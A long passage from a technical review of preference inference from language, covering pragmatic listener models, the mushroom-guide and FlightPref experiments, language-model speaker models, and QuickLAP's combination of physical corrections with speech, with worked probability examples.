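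To test the model, Sumers and colleagues asked people to act as guides for mushroom-picking tourists. They recruited 119 participants and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide knew the value of every feature and advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 utterances in total. The guide could see the first patch a tourist would visit. The tourist then visited zero, one or three unknown patches alone, giving horizons of 1, 2 and 4. Guides built each message from menus of nine instructions and sixteen descriptions, and never saw what the tourists picked.

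People favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting only one patch and descriptions otherwise, as the model predicts. The researchers then gave the messages to several artificial listeners and measured each listener's future reward, averaged over all 84 patches. A listener that picks at random scores 0, and one with perfect knowledge scores 1.75.

They also measured how much a message helps a listener that then learns from experience. Regret is the total reward lost over 25 choices compared with always picking the best mushroom, so lower is better.

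| Listener | Mean future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No language | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better on future reward than the one that was given it, presumably because some guides did not plan as far ahead as their instructions implied. It did slightly worse on regret, and Sumers and colleagues suspect that the extra uncertainty about the horizon slowed learning. Most of the fall in regret came from having any language at all. Even a literal reading lowered regret by 1.91 points, and the best pragmatic listener lowered it by another 0.81.

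The average also combines two types of message with very different results. Pragmatic reasoning raised the future reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. A listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would therefore have scored about 0.98, higher than any score in the table.

The large gain on instructions partly reflects a weak baseline. A literal listener told to take a solid green mushroom learns nothing about the value of green. It also has to keep obeying the instruction even after learning from experience that spotted green mushrooms are worth more. Scoring instructions as noisy choices, as in the previous section, would probably have produced some of the same gain without modeling the horizon.

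The researchers chose the speaker's β on the same messages, which may make the pragmatic listeners look slightly better than they are. But both the listener given the horizon and the one that inferred it beat the literal listener at every β from 1 to 10, so the result does not depend on that choice.

### When the speaker model is wrong

The main objection to pragmatic listeners is that people may not choose their words or actions as carefully as the model assumes. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the danger with a robot that knows pavement is allowed and tries to learn whether grass is too by watching someone walk. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking uses both surfaces equally often, but a person who wants to teach the robot always walks on the grass.

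Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 1/2 probability that walking on the grass is allowed, and then sees the person take the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is just walking lowers this probability to 1/3, while one that assumes the person is teaching and never makes mistakes lowers it to 0. If the person was in fact just walking, the second robot's certainty is unjustified.

Milli and Dragan prove a general result about such mismatches. If U(person, robot) is the payoff that the two share, then

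U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal) ≥ U(non-teacher, pragmatic)

The first step holds because the pragmatic robot is, by definition, the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a non-teacher. A robot that wrongly assumes someone is teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes they are not.

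To decide which robot to build, the designer has to know how large the gains and losses are and how common teachers are, not just how the payoffs rank. For example, payoffs of 10, 5, 5 and 4 satisfy the ranking. With those numbers, the pragmatic robot gains 5 points with each teacher and loses only 1 with each non-teacher, so it can be the better choice even if most people are not teaching.

Milli and Dragan's results with real people are more worrying. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with three colours of tile, each colour either safe or carrying a two-point penalty. Some participants just played, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. As expected, the pragmatic robot did worse than the literal robot with people who were just playing. But it also had no advantage with people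 who were trying to teach. Its accuracy with them was slightly lower than the literal robot's, though the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason the pragmatic robot did worse than the literal one with real people is that people vary. The teaching model fitted better than the ordinary model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot still did not fall behind, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too. A model that mixed both kinds of behaviour predicted people's actions much better, but using it did not improve the robot's guesses about the reward.

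A model that better predicts what people say can even be worse at inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan prove this, and their proof is easy to adapt to the courier. Suppose a company has nine remarks, three from customers who want quiet and six from customers who want speed. The quiet customers said "route A" twice and "the usual route" once. The speed customers said "route B" four times and "the usual route" twice. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives "the usual route" a probability of 1/3 for both groups, so with an even prior the robot learns nothing from it. If a less accurate model raises the probability for speed customers to 2/3, the same prior gives a 2/3 probability that the speaker wants speed. This happens to match the data, where two of the three such remarks came from speed customers.

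The less accurate speaker model recovers the preference better in this example because its error offsets a bad prior. With a prior of 1/3 for quiet and 2/3 for speed, the accurate model also gives 2/3. The practical lesson is to judge a speaker model by how well it recovers known preferences as well as how well it predicts what people will say.

Sumers and colleagues respond to this objection by having the listener infer the horizon, or how far ahead the speaker was thinking. Treating the horizon as uncertain leads to weaker inferences, and in their experiment this listener outperformed both listeners with a fixed horizon. Assuming H = 1, the cautious choice, hurt performance more than assuming H = 4, because people often chose their words with later patches in mind.

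The two studies use "literal" differently, so they conflict less than they seem to. Milli and Dragan's literal robot infers rewards from what people do, using a model of noisy choice. The literal listener in the mushroom study only follows instructions, so it was much easier to outperform.

The reply also covers only errors about the horizon. The mushroom listener had complete information about the possible messages, their meanings and which patch the guide could see. A courier's customer may have an unfamiliar phrase in mind or not know about a route, and estimating the horizon won't correct for either. Milli and Dragan's mixture model also allowed for differences in how much people teach, but it did not help. A designer can reasonably use pragmatic inference for instructions, where the measured gain was large, while keeping inferences from silence weak until data from real customers support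 them.

### Exaggeration and truthfulness

The loss on descriptions comes from the model's assumption that speakers exaggerate whenever it helps. In the table of messages, the false "Spotted is +2" scores higher than the true "Spotted is +1" at every horizon. The false message would be harmful if the guide also said "Green is +2", because the listener would then value a spotted red mushroom as highly as a solid green one, when the green one is actually worth twice as much.

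Earlier simulations had predicted this behaviour. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) compared a speaker that aims for accurate beliefs with one that aims for reward. The first always told the truth but earned the listener an average of 0.54 from the three options in view. The second earned 1.28, but 36% of its messages were true. When the second speaker had to advise on all nine options at once, 53% of its messages were true, and with no random errors all of them were. The most useful message for the long run was "Green is +2", which the speaker couldn't exaggerate because 2 is the top of the scale.

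A listener that expects exaggeration cannot assume that stated values are exact. The pragmatic listener in the mushroom study still gave +2 a substantial probability after hearing "Spotted is +1". The guides nearly always chose true values, so the literal listener's assumption that they were truthful was a good one. The attention checks may have strengthened this pattern, because they excluded anyone who chose the true value in fewer than seven of eight trials. In those trials the truth also led the tourist to a good mushroom, so the checks did not directly penalise helpful lies.

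People may say what is true rather than what would be most helpful partly because it is easier. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts* (2024) cites psychological evidence that working out what would be most helpful takes mental effort, since the speaker has to consider what the other person believes. A customer can state their preferences without working out how a robot will use that information.

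Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, combined the two aims in one speaker model. In two experiments, people weighed truth against usefulness, and when the two conflicted they made a gradual trade-off instead of always putting one first. *Linglib's Signaling Bandits*, a version of the model in computer code, gives the formula as

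U(u) = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × truthfulness − cost

Truthfulness is +1 for a true message and −1 for a false one, relevance is how much the message improves the listener's choices, and cost is the effort of producing the message. Linglib lists a fitted λ of 0.55 for participants in the first experiment whom the researchers did not push towards truthfulness or relevance.

If we measure relevance by the present reward in the table of messages, "Spotted is +2" scores 0.26 higher than "Spotted is +1" on relevance but 2 points lower on truthfulness. With λ = 0.55 and no difference in cost, the honest message scores 0.76 higher overall. A speaker with β = 3 would then exaggerate about once for every ten times they told the truth. Exaggeration would become the better choice only if λ exceeded 0.89.

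A listener built on this formula should trust descriptions more than the 2022 model does, but still allow for some exaggeration. Both 2023 experiments studied how speakers choose messages, so they do not show how much such a listener would gain. Customers may also exaggerate more than the mushroom guides did. Someone whose parcels have arrived late three times may say "I only care about speed" to make sure the robot takes notice, even if they would mind being woken by it.

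### Language models as the speaker

The mushroom model could list every possible message, but customers who type freely can say almost anything. Recent systems therefore use language models to supply the speaker model, the alternative messages, or both.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents CLIPS, a system that models a person as a cooperative planner who puts part of a shared plan into words. A language model scores how likely the person would be to say the observed sentence under each possible plan, and CLIPS combines this score with evidence from the person's actions. It identified people's goals much more accurately than literal instruction following or OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4V, and its judgements correlated strongly with those of human raters. However, CLIPS infers which goal a person is pursuing, not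 how they weigh one feature against another.

The same kind of score can capture what a customer left out. A language model's probabilities for all possible replies add up to one. If a prompt describes a customer who likes both quiet and short routes, some of the probability should go to replies that mention length, leaving less for "Quiet streets are good" than if the prompt described a customer who likes only quiet. The designer can use this score without listing alternative replies, but has to trust that the model omits things about as often as real customers do.

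Trusting the speaker model is easier to justify when the speaker is also a machine. In *Language and Experience*, the agent uses the same language model to interpret advice and to write advice for the next player, so its speaker model is correct by construction when the advice comes from another such agent.

Other researchers have a language model generate the alternatives. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) compares this approach with prompting a model directly for an interpretation. In one test item, someone is asked how a friend's performance was and replies, "Alex sang a song." The reply gives much less information than the question called for, which suggests the performance was dull. A courier that asks how a delivery went and hears "The parcel arrived" faces the same problem. Sentiment scoring would rate the reply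 as neutral, but a listener that considers what a satisfied customer would have said could recognise a complaint.

*PragReST* (2026) instead trains the language model itself to compare what someone said with what they could have said. It trains first on worked examples, then by reinforcement learning in which the model judges whether its own answers are correct. This reduces the need for human labels, but a model that consistently misreads some kind of remark could reward its own mistake. The test questions in both 2026 papers are about understanding conversation, so good scores would not show that a model can recover reward weights from what customers say.

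A system also has to drop a pragmatic inference when the person contradicts it. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) studies whether agents built on neural networks can do this selectively. It is straightforward for a system that keeps explicit probabilities, as long as every reward function that fits the literal meaning still has a probability above zero. Suppose the customer says "Quiet streets are good" and adds a minute later, "Short routes are good too." The courier that assumed an even choice among true statements gave (+1, +1) a probability of 0.25 after the first statement, so it can move to those weights at once. The courier that assumed customers mention everything that matters cannot, because it had already given those weights a probability of zero.

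## Reading utterances that pick an option and state a preference at once

"I'd like the cheap JetBlue flight" tells a booking agent which flight to book, so it is an instruction. Whether it also describes what the traveller likes depends partly on the other flights. If the list has two JetBlue flights, the traveller needs "cheap" to tell them apart and may not care much about price in general. If it has only one, "the JetBlue flight" would have been enough, so "cheap" is more likely to express a preference. "JetBlue" is just as uncertain, since it too may only identify the flight.

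An agent that treats such a sentence only as an instruction learns from which flight the speaker picked but ignores their choice of words, while one that treats it only as a description will infer that the speaker likes JetBlue, even if they used the name only to identify the flight. Lin and colleagues avoid choosing between these readings by assuming that the speaker may be giving an instruction or describing a preference.

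### A speaker with two aims

Their speaker model is a weighted average of two probabilities:

p(u | w, C) = α × p_action(u | w, C) + (1 − α) × p_reward(u | w)

Here *C* is the set of available flights and α is between 0 and 1. A speaker with a high α mainly wants the right flight today, while one with a low α mainly wants the agent to choose well later, so α plays a similar role to 1/H in the horizon model.

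The action part has two steps. The speaker chooses a flight *a*, then chooses words that would lead a listener to it:

p_action(u | w, C) = Σ p_refer(u | a, C) × p_opt(a | w, C)

The sum runs over the flights. For p_opt, Lin and colleagues use the noisy-choice formula with β set to infinity, because people in their data nearly always asked for their best flight. In this part, the agent learns about the weights only from which flight the speaker meant, so it makes no difference whether they called it "the JetBlue one" or "the cheap one".

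The reward part ignores the list of flights. It gives the probability that someone with given reward weights would describe their preferences in these words, so here "JetBlue" and "cheap" lead to different conclusions.

The agent applies Bayes' rule with this likelihood after each utterance. The flights change from round to round, but the weights stay the same.

Setting α = 1 leaves only the action part. Lin and colleagues argue that earlier methods assumed this, including those of MacGlashan and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues, which connect a command to behaviour and then infer a reward from the behaviour. This loses little for a command like "go to the red door", which states the whole goal, but more for a request for a JetBlue flight, which covers only part of what the traveller wants.

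### Two travellers and two rounds

Suppose the agent considers only two possible rewards, equally likely at first: that of a loyal traveller who cares only about flying JetBlue, and that of a thrifty one who cares only about paying little. The first list has a cheap JetBlue flight, an expensive Delta flight and an expensive American flight, so both travellers want the JetBlue flight.

Either traveller could call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the cheap flight". Both phrases identify it perfectly, so the action part gives each phrase a probability of 0.5 for both travellers. For the reward part, suppose people describing their preferences mention the feature they care about 90% of the time and the other feature 10%.

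The agent hears "the JetBlue flight". With α = 1, the likelihood is 0.5 for both travellers and the agent learns nothing. With α = 0.5, the likelihoods are:

- Loyal: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70
- Thrifty: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

The probability that the traveller is loyal to JetBlue therefore rises to 0.70. The second list has an expensive JetBlue flight, a cheap Delta flight and an expensive American flight. Now the two travellers want different flights, and each phrase fits only one of them.

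| Probability that the traveller is loyal | α = 1 (action only) | α = 0.5 (both) | α = 0 (wording only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "the JetBlue flight" in round 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| If they say "the JetBlue flight" again in round 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| If they say "the cheap flight" in round 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the traveller probably said "JetBlue" in the first round only to identify a flight. A wording-only agent has now heard each feature mentioned once, so its beliefs return to their starting point. The combined agent mostly recovers, because a loyal traveller would not have turned down the JetBlue flight. The action-only agent ends up certain only because the example assumes that nobody picks the wrong flight.

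The courier robot faces the same ambiguity when a customer says "Take the quiet route". Suppose a customer who wants route A calls it "the quiet route" half the time and "route A" otherwise. Suppose also that a customer describing their preferences picks evenly among the true statements. With β = 1 and α = 0.5, the utterance raises the probability that quiet has a weight of +1 from 0.33 to 0.80. The action part alone would raise it to 0.54. The average weight on short is −0.08, instead of −0.19 from the action part alone. The robot is more confident that the customer likes quiet and less inclined to conclude that they dislike short routes.

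### The flight-booking game

To test the model, Lin and colleagues collected FlightPref, a dataset of 2,568 utterances from 813 games. They paired online workers as customer and assistant and gave the customer made-up preferences, in the form of weights between −1 and 1 on eight features: four airlines, the price, the number of stops, the length of the longest stop and the time between landing and a meeting.

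In the first round, the customer described the best of three flights. In each later round, the pair saw three new flights, and the assistant could pick one or ask for another description. A correct pick earned 25 points, a wrong pick lost 100, and asking for a description lost 20. Customers therefore had a reason to teach the assistant their preferences as well as identify that round's best flight.

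Some of their messages, such as "i like the flight that is $64", only point to a flight, while others, such as "anything but american", mostly state a preference. Many, such as "one stop that is short", identify a flight and also reveal something about what the customer likes in general.

The researchers set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation. Their main measure was held-out accuracy, the share of 1,000 new sets of three flights for which the inferred weights pick the same flight as the true weights. Random guessing would get about 33%.

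| What the agent uses | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Wording only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Whichever single part works better, revealed each round | 62.9% |

For comparison, an agent given the exact values of three randomly chosen weights, and no information about the other five, would score 60.2%. The combined model did almost as well with partial information about all eight.

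The combined model's lead over the wording-only model is statistically significant but only 1.3 points. Using a speaker model, which calculates how likely each kind of customer is to use the words, made a bigger difference. When Lin and colleagues predicted the weights directly from the words instead, accuracy was 53.6% with one method and 52.7% with another. A designer who has time to build only one part should probably start with a good model of how people describe their preferences, at least if the agent will hear only a few utterances from each person.

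### Why wording helps early and actions help later

The combined model beat the action-only model after any number of utterances, but its advantage generally shrank as the game went on. Its advantage over the wording-only model generally grew, but was statistically significant only after five or more utterances.

Lin and colleagues explain this by noting that customers tended to mention their strongest preferences, so a single sentence could reveal the weights that mattered most. A single choice of flight reveals much less, because many sets of weights would lead to the same choice.

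In later rounds, customers often mentioned the same features again. A customer who has said twice that they love JetBlue adds little by saying it again. But each new set of flights involves a different trade-off, and the customer's choice gives evidence about all eight features, including those they never mention.

Repetition also makes the wording part overconfident, because the model counts every mention of JetBlue as new evidence. In the two-traveller example, a second mention of "the JetBlue flight" raises the wording-only probability from 0.90 to 0.99, even if the traveller is only repeating a phrase that worked before.

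### Choosing α

The 62.9% in the table comes from a model that used the better of the two parts in each round. Picking the better part required the true weights, so a real agent could not do this. But the result suggests that an agent that judged well which part to use for each utterance could gain almost 4 points over a fixed α of 0.5.

The form of a sentence does not reliably indicate which model will do better. The wording-only model did much better on long messages, such as one from a customer who would "never fly with delta and american" and went on to explain why they liked long stopovers. The action-only model had its largest advantage, 37 points, on "the cheaper the better". A classifier would probably label that message a description because it states a general preference, but it covers only one feature, while the flight the customer wanted gave evidence about the rest. The number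 of features a message covers may therefore be a better cue than its grammar.

Even with a fixed α, the influence of each part varies with the utterance. Suppose the traveller in the example says "the 9:40 flight". Neither of the two possible travellers would describe their preferences that way, so the reward part is zero for both, and the agent learns only from the flight even though α is 0.5. This adjustment works only if the two parts produce probabilities on a comparable scale. If the reward part spreads its probability over many more possible sentences than the action part, its probabilities will be smaller and the action part will dominate. Setting α to 0.5 therefore may not give the parts equal influence, and a team would do better to fit α to messages from its own users.

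The agent could also learn a separate α for each person, since Lin and colleagues noticed that some customers mostly pointed to flights while others described as much of their reward as they could. If it starts by treating every value of α as equally likely, hearing "the 9:40 flight" raises the average α from 0.50 to 0.67. If both travellers also wanted that flight, a later request for "the JetBlue flight" from the first list would raise the probability of loyalty to 0.63 instead of 0.70. The researchers left adaptive methods like this to future work.

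### Limits of the experiment

Each customer in FlightPref acted out exact weights assigned at random, so a customer might have to pretend to like expensive flights with long stops. Real travellers know their own preferences less precisely, and many want the same things, such as a low price. The model's uniform prior suits the game, but with real customers it would ignore the evidence that these shared preferences provide.

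Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to rate their own preferences for flights and then choose a flight from each of five sets of three. People's choices did not always match their ratings, and even an exact Bayesian assistant predicted them much less accurately than it predicted the choices of simulated travellers. In FlightPref, by contrast, the customer's description and the correct flight came from the same list of weights.

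The evaluation used the 91 highest-scoring games, which came from the pairs who communicated best, so accuracy on ordinary conversations could be lower. With only three flights in each set, it was usually easy to tell which one the customer meant. Lin and colleagues expect actions to be even more useful in richer settings, where behaviour can reveal trade-offs that are hard to put into words, but FlightPref does not test this.

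Both parts of the system also use BERT, an early Google language model, and the listener that matched words to flights was right only 74% of the time. When the researchers excluded the rounds it got wrong, the combined model's lead over the wording-only model grew to 6 points after six utterances. A current language model should make fewer of these mistakes. An app can avoid them altogether by asking the customer to tap the flight as well as describe it.

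### Newer tests

Most later studies have used FlightPref's flights but not its conversations. An exception is *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, in which Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) took the customers' messages for 20 sets of weights and asked GPT-4 which of the eight features each message made relevant. They then assumed that the other features did not matter to that choice. If a customer said "the JetBlue flight", for example, the researchers would assume that the customer would still prefer it if the two flights swapped prices.

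This method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a method that used only the choices. It also used separate preferences about each feature, so the words do not account for all of the improvement. The method treats every feature a customer mentions as a reason for the choice, so it would wrongly infer a preference for JetBlue from a customer who says "JetBlue" only to identify a flight.

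Qiu and colleagues' flight task has choices but no descriptions. After five rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini correctly predicted new choices 42% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 51% and people 47%, all far below the Bayesian assistant. The researchers also asked models to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, then used a separate program to calculate the best flight from those ratings. For models without special training, this worked better than asking for a flight directly.

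Newer small models still do not solve the problem without training. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of flight task, with up to 25 choices per traveller. Three small open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families scored between 40% and 42% without training. Prompting them to write down and revise guesses about the traveller's preferences raised this to between 42% and 48%, and training them with those written guesses raised the best model to 76.0%. Training that model on the raw history of choices instead gave 74.4%, so the explicit guesses added only a little to the gain from training.

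A trained model can also contain more information about a traveller's preferences than it uses to recommend flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared versions of Gemma 2 with an ideal Bayesian assistant. The version trained to imitate the assistant matched 84% of its recommendations, and the version trained on travellers' true choices matched 69%. The researchers found unused information in the second version when they extracted its estimates of the traveller's preferences from its internal activity. This is another reason to have a language model estimate the weights and leave the choice of flight to an explicit calculation.

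Tests with full conversations cover larger and more recent models but measure something slightly different. *Trip+* (2026) evaluates agents that plan trips over several turns with a simulated user. GPT-5.4 scored highest on satisfying that user, at 0.52. The models were better at meeting explicit constraints than at matching preferences the user only implied.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 current models. Its travel tasks build on *UserBench* (2025), in which simulated travellers reveal their preferences gradually and indirectly. The models scored between 83 and 94 out of 100 for meeting the needs travellers expressed. These scores look far better than the one from *Trip+*, but they leave out needs the traveller never voiced, where inference would matter most. An OpenAI model both played the travellers and judged the results, which may have favoured other OpenAI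 models.

Even strong models sometimes misread a phrase that was meant to identify one option. In one of Deng and colleagues' tasks, the traveller wanted a direct train that left at 17:00. GLM 5.3 Flash and two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, took this to mean 17:00 or later and chose a cheaper train at 19:00. But across all the tasks in which travellers revised their plans, the models made the right final choice in 537 of 570 conversations.

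Some designers avoid the ambiguity by not treating choices as evidence of preference. *MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a cinema-booking assistant, built on GPT-5.4, that stores only the preferences people state and uses cues such as "must" and "prefer" to separate firm requirements from weaker preferences. In a study with 33 people, bookings made with the assistant left fewer firm requirements unmet than bookings made with a version without this memory, though people were not significantly faster or more likely to complete the task.

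This is close to setting α = 0, which is reasonable for a single booking, where there are few choices to learn from. But an assistant that did this while serving the same person for months would miss the evidence that helped most in the later rounds of FlightPref.

None of these scores is comparable with FlightPref's 59.1%, because the tasks differ in the evidence models receive or in how they are scored. Lin and colleagues have released their data and code, so a team can run the missing test by giving a current model the messages and flights from the 91 evaluation games, asking it for the eight weights after each message, and measuring how often those weights pick the right flight from new sets.

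## Combining words with physical corrections and other evidence

Suppose the courier robot sets off along route B, the short noisy one. The customer reroutes it by hand to route A and remarks, "Quiet streets are good." The robot can multiply the likelihoods of these two pieces of evidence:

P(w | c, u) ∝ P(c | w) × P(u | w) × P(w)

Here *c* is the correction and *u* is the utterance. We can score the correction as a noisy choice of A over B with β = 1, and the utterance with an error rate of 0.1.

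| Evidence used | Quiet is +1 | Short is −1 | Average weight on short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction only | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.27 |
| Words only | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.43 | −0.20 |

The remark is only about quiet, but it also changes the estimate for length. The correction alone could mean that the customer rejected route B because it was noisy or because it was short. The remark makes noise the more likely reason, so the correction becomes weaker evidence against short routes.

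The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. This means that someone who already knew the customer's weights could not predict the remark any better after seeing the correction. The condition fails if a headache leads a customer to both reroute the robot and praise quiet streets on the same afternoon. Because the two events share a temporary cause, together they are weaker evidence of lasting preferences than the same two events a month apart.

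The condition also fails when the same information reaches the robot twice. If the robot counted the single reroute twice, the probability that quiet has weight +1 would rise to 0.57 instead of 0.47. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on robot control, describes how systems that pass estimates between components have the same problem, becoming more certain than the evidence warrants when information from one source arrives along two paths.

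When one piece of evidence depends on the other, the exact formula is P(c | w) × P(u | c, w). The second term is the probability that a person with these weights who has just made this correction would say these words. This form suits a driver who grabs the wheel and explains why.

### How QuickLAP combines a push and a sentence

Abi Nader and colleagues start from this exact form in QuickLAP, their system for learning from steering corrections and speech. It compares the path the car had planned with the path after the driver's correction. The difference in feature values is ΔΦ, and the likelihood of the correction is roughly

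P(c | w) ≈ exp(w · ΔΦ − λ × effort)

Effort is the squared distance between the two paths, and it accounts for people's reluctance to make large corrections. It doesn't depend on the weights, so it cancels out when the system compares one set of weights with another.

On its own, this likelihood assumes that the driver wanted every change the push caused. If steering away from a cone takes the car off the centre of its lane, the weight on lane-keeping falls. QuickLAP uses speech to infer which changes the driver intended. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds another kind of correction, in which the person moves something in the scene rather than moving the robot.

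Its first language model marks the relevant features, and its second proposes a shift for each weight, μ, with a confidence, *m*, between 0 and 1. The update treats μ as a noisy measurement of the gap between the driver's weight and the car's current one, with standard deviation

σ = k(1 − m) / (m + 0.001)

With *k* = 1, a confidence of 0.76 gives a variance, σ², of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.33 gives about 4.

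The relevance marks set the prior precision, Λ, which is how strongly the system holds a weight at its current value. It is about 1 for relevant features and much higher for irrelevant ones. If *d* is the change in one weight, its log posterior is, apart from a constant,

d ΔΦ − Λd²/2 − (μ − d)²/(2σ²)

The three terms come from the correction, the prior and the words. The best value of *d* is where the slope is zero:

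ΔΦ − Λd + (μ − d)/σ² = 0

Multiplying by σ² and collecting the terms in *d* gives the update:

d = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Suppose the correction increases the car's distance from a cone by 0.5 on the feature's scale, and the language model proposes raising the weight by 1.

| Case | Λ | σ² | ΔΦ | μ | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction without words | 1 | – | 0.5 | – | 0.50 |
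| Precise sentence | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Vague sentence | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Feature marked irrelevant | 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |

The update is a weighted average of μ and ΔΦ/Λ, the change that the correction would cause on its own. The words have a weight of 1/(Λσ² + 1), which is 91% for the precise sentence and 20% for the vague one.

In the experiments, Λ was about a million for irrelevant features, so their weights hardly moved. This prevents accidental changes, but if the language model wrongly marks a feature as irrelevant, steering harder will not help. The exception is when the second model reports a confidence of exactly 1, which makes σ² zero and moves the weight by the full μ even if the feature is marked irrelevant. A designer should cap the confidence slightly below 1 to prevent this, and use a smaller Λ so that repeated corrections can overcome a wrong mark.

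QuickLAP also stores only its best estimate of each weight and resets the precision at every intervention. The tenth consistent correction therefore moves a weight as much as the first. A system that decides when to ask questions would also need to store its uncertainty about each weight.

### Results in simulation and with people

The researchers normalised the learned and true weights and measured the squared difference between them, so the error depends only on the weights' relative sizes. They simulated a robot arm carrying a block past an obstacle, and a car in four scenes. Each figure is an average over six phrasings.

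| Task | Corrections only | Corrections with relevance marks | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

Knowing which features mattered halved the error in the cone-and-puddle scene but hardly helped the arm, where most of the improvement came from the proposed shifts. The paper's headline reduction of over 70% holds in the two simplest driving scenes. The average error across all four driving scenes fell by 59%, and the arm's error fell by 56%. The best result, 0.076, also depended heavily on phrasing, since the reported spread around it was 0.109.

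For comparison, if we scale each list of weights to length one, a learner that put weight only on cones would have an error of about 0.05 in the cone-and-puddle scene and 0.14 in the three-lane scene. QuickLAP came close to this in the first scene but not in the second. All the simulated remarks were about avoiding the cone, but the true weights in the three-lane scene put even more value on avoiding other cars, which the system could not have learned from "Steer clear of the cone".

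A "language only" version, which leaves ΔΦ out of the update formula, did as well as the full system in simulation. Its error was 0.043 for the arm and 0.202 in the four-lane scene. In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected the arm with a 3D mouse while speaking, and the two versions again had similar errors.

The result was different when 15 non-experts used a steering wheel. The full system had significantly lower error than corrections or language alone, and participants ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

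In simulation, the correction term added little because the language model could work out a good shift in the weights by itself. The feedback was easy to interpret because a planner that knew the true weights generated the corrections, and the remarks all matched the single intention of avoiding the obstacle. Real drivers were less precise, and when the language model's confidence in what they meant is low, the correction term still moves the weights in a sensible direction.

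The study has limits beyond its size. Participants first watched the driving they were supposed to teach, so the study tested whether they could pass on a given preference but didn't test whether the system could discover their own. Recording, transcription and the two model calls took about three to six seconds per intervention. A car would usually have passed the cone by then, so the update mainly helps at the next cone.

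### Whether the correction counts twice

The "language only" version also uses the physical correction. The language models are still given how much the correction changed every feature, and the cap on each proposed shift depends on the correction too. One of the six remarks to the arm was "AHH!", which names no feature, so any specific shift the model proposed in response had to be based on the rest of the prompt.

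The error rose when Abi Nader and colleagues withheld the feature changes and the current weights from the language model, so the "language only" results depended heavily on the physical correction. The test doesn't show how much of the correction's contribution was legitimate, such as helping to identify the object, and how much came from reusing evidence that the full system had already counted.

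QuickLAP begins with the exact formula, in which the probability of the words depends on the correction. The repetition can enter when QuickLAP replaces that probability with the noise model for μ, which leaves out the correction. This replacement is valid only if the error in μ is independent of the correction.

Suppose a driver shouts "Careful!" while making the correction from the earlier example. The language model proposes μ = 1 for the cone, but only because the prompt reports that the distance from the cone rose. With σ² = 1, the weight goes up by 0.75 instead of the 0.50 that the correction alone would justify. If the model had proposed 0.5, the weight would have been correct, but a system that tracked precision would have doubled the precision from 1 to 2 despite having no new information.

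The correction can also count for too little. The prompt that asks for μ lists the "Current Reward Weights after a Physical Intervention Update". If the driver wants the weight to rise by 1, and the correction has already raised it by 0.5, a sensible model will propose the remaining 0.5. But in the formula, μ is the change from the old weight, so the weight rises by only 0.5 in total. Nobody has measured which of these errors is more common. A team could find out by pairing the same sentence with corrections from other episodes. The shift for "AHH!" will probably change with the correction, but the shift for "Steer clear of the cone" should barely change.

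The cleanest remedy is to estimate the term that QuickLAP replaced. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) scores words by prompting a language model to role-play a person with each possible goal. A designer could do the same for each candidate reward and add the correction to the prompt. If "Careful!" is equally likely under every candidate, only the correction changes the weights. This method requires one query per candidate, whereas QuickLAP requires two in total.

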